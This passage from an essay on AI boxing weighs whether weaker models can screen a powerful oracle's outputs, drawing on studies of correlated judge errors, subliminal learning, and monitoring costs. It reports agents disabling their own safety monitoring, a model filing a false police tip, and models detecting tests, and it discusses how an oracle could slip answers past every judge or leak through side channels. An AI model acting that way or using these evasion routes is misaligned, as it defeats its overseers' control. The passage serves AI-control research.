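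About half the faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program, and every shared fault they had examined appeared in programs from both universities. Four students, for example, had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles gives the same result as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to make the same mistake.

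Supporters of the voting method attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what the study had done. Knight and Leveson had studied a single small program and claimed only that voting may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. The agents came from several companies and wrote in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the trial. These programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Changing the company didn't eliminate shared failures. Among 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agents, 87 failed on exactly the same cases.

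Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three that went with the majority. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, but the worst group failed only 419 times, because two sound programs can outvote a very bad one. Operators would get the same protection if several screening models of mixed quality voted on each output, though voting can't correct a mistake that most of the group shares.

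### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared mistakes in the answers of more than 350 models. One of their datasets covered 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from random choice. In another dataset of 349 models, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

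Coming from the same company raised this agreement by 2 percentage points in the first dataset and 7 in the second, where sharing a base architecture added nearly 8. The more accurate two models were, the more often their mistakes matched, even if they had different makers and designs. This weakens the 2012 hope that oracles with different source code would contradict one another's lies, although Kim and colleagues measured honest mistakes, and lies may follow a different pattern.

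Kim and colleagues also tested using one model's answers to mark another's. The judge passes any wrong answer that it would have given too, so it overrates models less accurate than itself, especially related ones. It also underrates more accurate models: if an oracle answers 100 hard questions correctly and the judge answers only 70 of them correctly, the judge will mark the other 30 correct answers as wrong. A model screening an oracle's answers for truth would therefore raise many false alarms and still pass the errors it shares with the oracle.

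Goel and colleagues measured similarity in a way that allows for ability, since two good models agree often just because both are usually right. The basic formula is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the errors of the two correlated checkers in the example above were independent, both would be right on 81 per cent of cases and both wrong on 1 per cent, so they would agree on 82 per cent. They are actually both right on 85.5 per cent and both wrong on 5.5 per cent, so they agree on 91 per cent, and κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model assigns to each wrong option.

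Goel and colleagues used this measure to compare nine judges with 39 other models on difficult questions. The judges decided whether each free-form answer was correct, without seeing the solution. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for the models' real accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model 71 per cent correct and a large Llama model 67 per cent, although the Llama model scored 51 per cent on the multiple-choice version and the small Qwen model scored 41.

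The same paper also found that students in weak-to-strong training gained more when they and their supervisors made different mistakes. Among 130 models from many developers, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, a more capable screening model will share more of the oracle's errors.

These results are correlations. To show that similarity itself biases a judge, researchers would have to make a model less similar without making it less capable, and Goel and colleagues did not know how to do that. Their measure also requires multiple-choice questions, which are very different from two pages of text about a new drug.

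Larger panels have the same limit. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI judges, which made the panel worth about 2.2 independent judges. By the usual formula, k judges whose errors all have correlation ρ with each other are worth k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges, so at 0.39 even an unlimited number would be worth no more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten other judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that varying the model family, the style of the instructions or the training seed did not remove the shared errors.

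A panel of models may collectively know more than its majority vote shows. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent. Instead of having screening models vote, operators can hold back an answer whenever any model objects. This lets them act on warnings that the majority would have overruled, though they will also stop more harmless answers.

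### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Besides sharing mistakes, related models can pass traits to each other. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They remove everything except the numbers from its output and train a student model on them. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than before. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found that this works as long as the teacher and student share a base model, meaning that both started from the same trained network.

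Researchers disagreed about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all the student's parameters instead of a small add-on, and that it usually faded if the student's standing instructions changed between training and testing. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction.

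Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran a much larger set of trials on small models and did find transfer between unrelated ones, but it was far weaker. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97 per cent of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, and the typical increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting parameters and a different order of training text, 19 per cent of students did, with a typical increase of 0.8 points. A smaller study could easily miss an effect of that size. Contrary to Nief and colleagues, they also found transfer when they trained all of a student's parameters.

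When students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of from its finished text, Tang and colleagues saw no consistent difference between students built from the same model as the teacher and other students. Nearly all this work concerns harmless preferences for animals, trees or colours, and much of the detailed evidence comes from very small models.

Developers commonly make a small model by training it on a larger one's outputs. If they made the screening model from the oracle this way, it might inherit preferences that no inspection of the training text would reveal. Reading the oracle's answers doesn't carry the same risk, because reading doesn't change a model's parameters.

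### What operators gain from a shared recipe

Similar models also have advantages, mainly that they share a language and that people already know how they behave. Models don't need to be closely related to share a language, since models from different companies judged one another without difficulty in most of these experiments.

How well a model's behaviour is known depends more on its family. *CritICL* (2026) ranked small and large models' mistakes by how often each kind occurred. The combined ranking for small models closely matched that of a large model in the same family, with a correlation of 0.91 for Qwen and 0.88 for Llama. Even a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters shared seven of its ten most common kinds of mistake with a 72-billion-parameter one. Researchers who have studied a small model closely therefore have a good idea of what kinds of mistakes a larger model in the same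 family will make.

The same similarity makes the small model a poor judge of those mistakes. If both models tend to overlook the same kind of toxicity, the small one will not flag it. People who know the small model well can still order a laboratory test for that toxicity, so a similar model is more useful for helping operators decide what to check than for checking outputs itself.

Operators could take the screening model from another company. The two models would still share a language, and their errors would be less correlated, though Kim and colleagues' figures suggest the drop would be small. Knight and Leveson thought engineers should stop relying on chance to make programs differ. They pointed to hardware designers, who work out how parts might fail together and then change the design to prevent it. Operators could do something similar by planting harmful answers among ordinary ones,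 recording which harmful answers each candidate model misses, and choosing the two models whose misses overlap least.

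## Which arguments against boxing change when a weaker model reads the output

Even a carefully chosen pair of screening models will miss some harmful answers. But the classic case against boxing was mainly that no reader could screen the outputs, or that any machine able to do so would make matters worse, so it did not depend on how many answers a reader missed. Most of these arguments date from a time when the only available readers were people and very simple programs.

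### Persuasion

Yudkowsky's AI-box games supported the argument that a clever enough AI can talk people into releasing it. A screening model makes this harder, because the AI's output has to get past the model and still persuade the human gatekeeper. Even a model that knows little chemistry can notice an appeal for release in an answer about enzymes.

Text can sway models too. In the debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, arguments that helped people correct their judgments did not help weaker models, so operators have no reason to assume that a model is harder to mislead than a person. But they can treat a screening model in ways that no person would accept. They can erase its memory after every message, so the oracle can't spend four hours trying to persuade it, as Yudkowsky did with David McFadzean. They can show it the same message a hundred times under differently worded instructions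 and count how often it is swayed. They also never need to give it the power to open the box.

The benefit depends on what the operators do with the messages the model flags. If they send them to people for review, those people will be reading the oracle's most suspicious messages. Deleting every flagged message avoids this, but then nobody learns which ones were flagged by mistake. A compromise is to use reviewers who cannot open the box and have no contact with the people who can.

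### Volume

Even a gatekeeper who was impossible to persuade would fail if the AI wrote more than people could read. This matters more now that companies run many copies of a model at once than it did when designers imagined a single oracle answering occasional questions.

Suppose the copies write a million 500-word answers a day. At 250 words a minute, each answer takes two minutes to read, so reading them all takes about 33,300 hours. The operators would need about 4,170 people reading for eight hours a day. If a screening model reads everything and passes on 1 per cent, about 42 people can read the answers it passes on.

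Without a model, forty-two people could still read 1 per cent of the answers by picking them at random. The model helps by picking answers that are more likely to be harmful. If 100 of the million answers are harmful, for example, the 10,000 that the model flags might include 90 of them.

| What people read | Readers needed | Harmful answers they see |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | About 4,170 | 100 |
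| A random 1 per cent | About 42 | 1 on average |
| The 1 per cent that the model flags | About 42 | 90 |

Each reader would see about 240 flagged answers a day, only about two of them harmful, and might well start to skim. Two minutes is also long enough to read a drug recipe but not to judge it. If each flagged answer took an hour, the operators would need 1,250 people, still far fewer than they would need to study all million answers that carefully.

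Anthropic faced a similar problem in 2026, when it searched its records for cases where its models had reached the internet during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how a first scan searched about 481 million transcripts for signs such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. At two minutes each, enough time to read about 500 words, one person would have needed about 38,000 working days to review them, and many were probably much longer than that.

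That search found no other incident as serious as the four Anthropic already knew about. An earlier search, also using AI agents, covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out a set that contained the fourth incident. The volume of output is therefore no longer a decisive objection to screening, but a model can only screen what it is given. Anthropic was also reviewing old records, whereas a screening model has to finish before anyone acts on the answer.

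Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes automated monitoring of its agents' everyday work inside the company that leaves about 50 runs a week for people to review. A few people can study 50 runs properly, but they depend almost entirely on the automated stages to choose the right ones.

### Whether a reader must be dangerous

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom rejected an interpreter AI because they thought only a machine of human ability could understand prose, and that such a machine would need controlling too. The usual vocabulary made this hard to question. Sotala and Yampolskiy divided AI into narrow systems and AGI, and included a robust understanding of natural language in their description of AGI, so a program that could read was classed with the dangerous machines by definition. They noted that they used two categories for simplicity and that the real division might not be so clean.

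In 2023, GPT-4 could follow an argument about enzymes but was nowhere near able to overpower its operators. This removes the general objection to an interpreter, that an AI capable enough to understand the output would also be capable of overpowering its operators.

The objection that a capable screener would itself be hard to trust still applies to screening tasks that require a lot of understanding. For example, a model that could predict a new compound's effect on the liver might need nearly as much pharmacological knowledge as the oracle, so operators could hardly trust it on the grounds that it is weak.

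### Complicated safeguards

Armstrong preferred simple safeguards because complicated ones give a clever AI more to exploit. A language model that screens outputs is a very complicated safeguard, so his objection applies to it.

The operators can answer this objection by applying Armstrong's own method of throttling to the screening model instead of the oracle. The model could be limited to three verdicts: pass the answer on, pass it on with a warning, or destroy it. An oracle that completely controlled the model could then at worst get its answer delivered without a warning, or have a useful answer destroyed. An ordinary program can check that the verdict is one of the three.

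This protection disappears if the operators also ask the screening model to summarise the answer, as a busy gatekeeper would want. A manipulated model could then repeat the oracle's argument in its own words, and the gatekeeper might trust the summary more than the original. Armstrong's objection therefore still applies to a screening model that writes free text.

His objection also applies to any safeguard that the AI can change. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two cases from October in which OpenAI's agents weakened the company's safety monitoring during routine coding work. The agents could access the software that monitored them, which a boxed oracle could not. An operator who runs the screening model on a separate computer, connected only by the link that delivers the answers, gets some of the simplicity Armstrong valued in a wall.

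### The bottom link

Sotala and Yampolskiy objected that Armstrong's chain of AIs depends entirely on the first one, which may be as hard to make trustworthy as a superintelligence. The first AI wouldn't need to be as trustworthy if it screened outputs, because a mistake about one answer doesn't commit the operators to trusting the next.

The operators can also test the weaker model more easily than they can test an oracle, because they can plant answers they already know to be harmful. If the model catches all of 300 planted answers chosen at random from a collection, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that it misses less than about 1 per cent of answers like those in the collection. But people or existing models wrote the collection, and a stronger oracle may write harmful answers of a kind that nobody thought to include.

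Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic advised developers in November 2026 to check AI graders against human experts, and to measure how often a model rejects harmless requests as well as how often it complies with harmful ones. Both recommendations apply to a screening model. The second matters because a screener that destroyed every answer would get a perfect score on planted harmful answers.

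A model's weakness is a reason to think it can't carry out a plan against its operators, but it is little evidence of how well the model does its job. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, had submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. A model too weak for a takeover can still do things its operators don't want. This is another reason to limit a screening model to giving verdicts, so that it can't contact the police or anyone else.

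The objection about the bottom link is therefore now about error rates. Operators can find a first AI too weak to betray them, but they still have to measure how often it is wrong.

### Semantic tripwires

Babcock and colleagues thought nobody could yet write a tripwire that responds to the meaning of an AI's plans, because nobody knew how a general AI would represent a plan. Operators can now describe a forbidden plan in English and ask a language model whether a text contains it, but they will still miss any plan the AI never writes down.

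Developers already use monitors of this general kind. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a long-running model after failures that its earlier tests had missed. Before restoring limited access, the company added monitoring of whole runs, which can reveal a pattern in steps that each look innocent.

Erasing the screening model's memory after every message protects it from gradual persuasion but prevents it from noticing that twenty harmless answers add up to a harmful one. Operators could use two models, one that sees only the current message and one that reads the full record, and stop the run if either flags a problem. The second would still be open to gradual persuasion, but the oracle would have to get past both.

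A programmer's "assert" statement is either true or false, while a language model's verdict is closer to a probability. The operators have to choose how suspicious the model must be before it stops a run. Let p be the probability that a run is harmful, F the cost of stopping a harmless run, and M the cost of letting a harmful one continue. Stopping the run is worthwhile when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means when

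p > F / (F + M)

If a harmful run would be 999 times as bad as a needless stop, the model should stop any run with more than a 0.1 per cent chance of being harmful. This threshold is only as reliable as the model's estimates. If the model assigns a 0.05 per cent chance of harm to each run in a group where one in fifty is harmful, it will let them all continue.

So people can now design semantic tripwires, though they can't make them exact. Babcock and colleagues worried most about an AI planning to take over the world. In that case, M is so large that almost any suspicion would justify stopping. Operators who followed the formula strictly would stop nearly everything and soon be tempted to turn the tripwire off.

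### Cost

Babcock and colleagues warned that developers in a race will not use containment that slows them down. Screening by a small model is cheap by their standards. If the model costs a tenth as much per word as the oracle, reading each answer once adds about a tenth to the bill. Reading each answer ten times would double the bill, which is still within the "medium" grade of containment. Human gatekeepers were always the expensive part, and the model cuts their number from thousands to dozens.

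False alarms are now the larger burden. In the example with a million answers a day, the model flags 9,910 harmless ones to catch 90 harmful ones. If catching 99 meant flagging 5 per cent of all answers, the operators would need 208 readers instead of 42, and nearly 50,000 harmless answers would wait for a decision every day.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on this trade-off in the company's biology filters, which block requests that might help someone make a weapon. Amodei writes that very few misses mean a significant number of false alarms, that biologists joke about the filters, and that competitors advertise more permissive ones. Those filters guard against dangerous users rather than the model's own aims, but a screening model for drug designs would annoy many of the same customers.

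Developers do sometimes accept such losses. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but held back general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards. He said this probably used up much of its lead. He was defending his company against criticism, so he had good reason to stress its sacrifices. But OpenAI has made a comparable choice. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*, it cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, reportedly because the model showed more deception in internal tests than its predecessors.

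Given these cases, it is hard to argue that competitive companies will never make sacrifices for caution. The cases are much weaker evidence of what a company would do if a rival were about to overtake it, which is the situation Babcock and colleagues had in mind.

### A reader that is far too weak

None of this helps much if the oracle is vastly more capable than the screening model. In three of the four games that Engels and colleagues studied, overseers already failed most of the time at a gap of 400 rating points.

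The gap between a screening model and the newest models also grows faster than it used to. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises METR's finding that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. A one-year-old screening model is therefore about as far behind as a two-year-old one would have been before. METR also learned of three models, or one every month or two, that Anthropic had finished training between July and October and had not released when the report came out.

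Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk, to keep information from other developers. A company that bought its screening model elsewhere might not know how far ahead the newest systems were.

Yudkowsky still thinks such schemes will fail against a superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that developers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to overpower humanity. They must then rely on those methods with an AI that is strong enough to do so, and if the methods fail, nobody will be left to learn from the failure. Yudkowsky and Soares also reject plans to have AIs work out how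 to make a superintelligence safe, because they think an AI clever enough to do this would already be too dangerous to trust.

This argument applies well to screening. People or systems short of superintelligence wrote all the planted answers that a screening model caught in testing, so its record is no evidence about what a superintelligence would write. A long series of successes might make the operators overconfident.

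Supporters can accept this and reply that they intend screening for the systems that come before superintelligence. AI control researchers study how developers can use such systems safely even if the systems are trying to work against them. Some evidence suggests that monitoring is useful at this stage. In a June progress report, METR (2026) judged that the models of the time would find it very hard to disable or fool Anthropic's monitors.

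The reply would be stronger if monitoring were the main reason for present safety. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than the company's safeguards. As those abilities grow, safety will have to depend more on screening, just as the gap in ability between the two models makes screening less reliable.

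The reply therefore succeeds only if operators stop relying on a screening model in time. They could decide beforehand what share of planted answers it must catch, and refuse to run any oracle whose answers it catches less often. If screening gets worse gradually, as it did in the experiments with language models, this would work because operators would see the catch rate falling. But an oracle that could behave well during the test would defeat it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the change that matters to come without such a warning, and no experiment on weaker systems can show that they are wrong.

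### Answers that every judge approves

Some harmful answers would get past any number of judges. Suppose a share s of harmful answers looks good to every available judge, and each judge independently misses a share m of the others. With n judges, the share that gets through is

s + (1 − s)mⁿ

If 2 per cent of harmful answers fool every judge (s) and each judge independently misses 10 per cent of the rest (m), one judge lets through 11.8 per cent, two let through about 3 per cent, and three let through 2.1 per cent. Further judges make almost no difference, because the total can't fall below s. An oracle that can tell which of its answers fool every judge can send only those.

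Operators can't measure s by planting answers, because they can't recognise the answers they would need to plant. Tests of the oracle itself have a related problem. In a March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that alignment test results may be weaker evidence than they look because models notice they are being tested.

Laboratory and clinical tests of the oracle's new drug may reveal harm that every reader missed. Some other advice can't be tested this way. If the operators ask how to reorganise a country's electricity grid, they may be unable to try the plan on a small scale, and then their only evidence before acting is that all the judges approved it.

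### Ways around the reader

A screening model can't stop messages that don't pass through it. Yampolskiy's example of an AI that sends Morse code with its cooling fan requires the same engineering solution with or without a screening model. Ordinary mistakes are a more likely cause of leaks than this kind of signaling. In all four incidents in Anthropic's assessment, a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet during tests, although the models had been told they had no access. A screening model that read only their final answers would have seen what happened too late to prevent it.

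Screening by a weaker model also doesn't help when a developer uses no box. If each of ten developers has an independent 5 per cent chance of running a dangerous system unconfined in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 40 per cent. Cheap screening might persuade some of them to be more careful. But even if it cut each developer's chance to 1 per cent, the chance that at least one runs such a system unconfined would still be nearly 10 per cent a year.

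Many developers have also stopped building anything like an oracle. They sell agents that write software and use websites, and a classic box would make these agents almost useless. A screening model can read an agent's commands before a computer runs them, but a long task may involve thousands of commands, and each one that passes takes effect without a gatekeeper seeing it.
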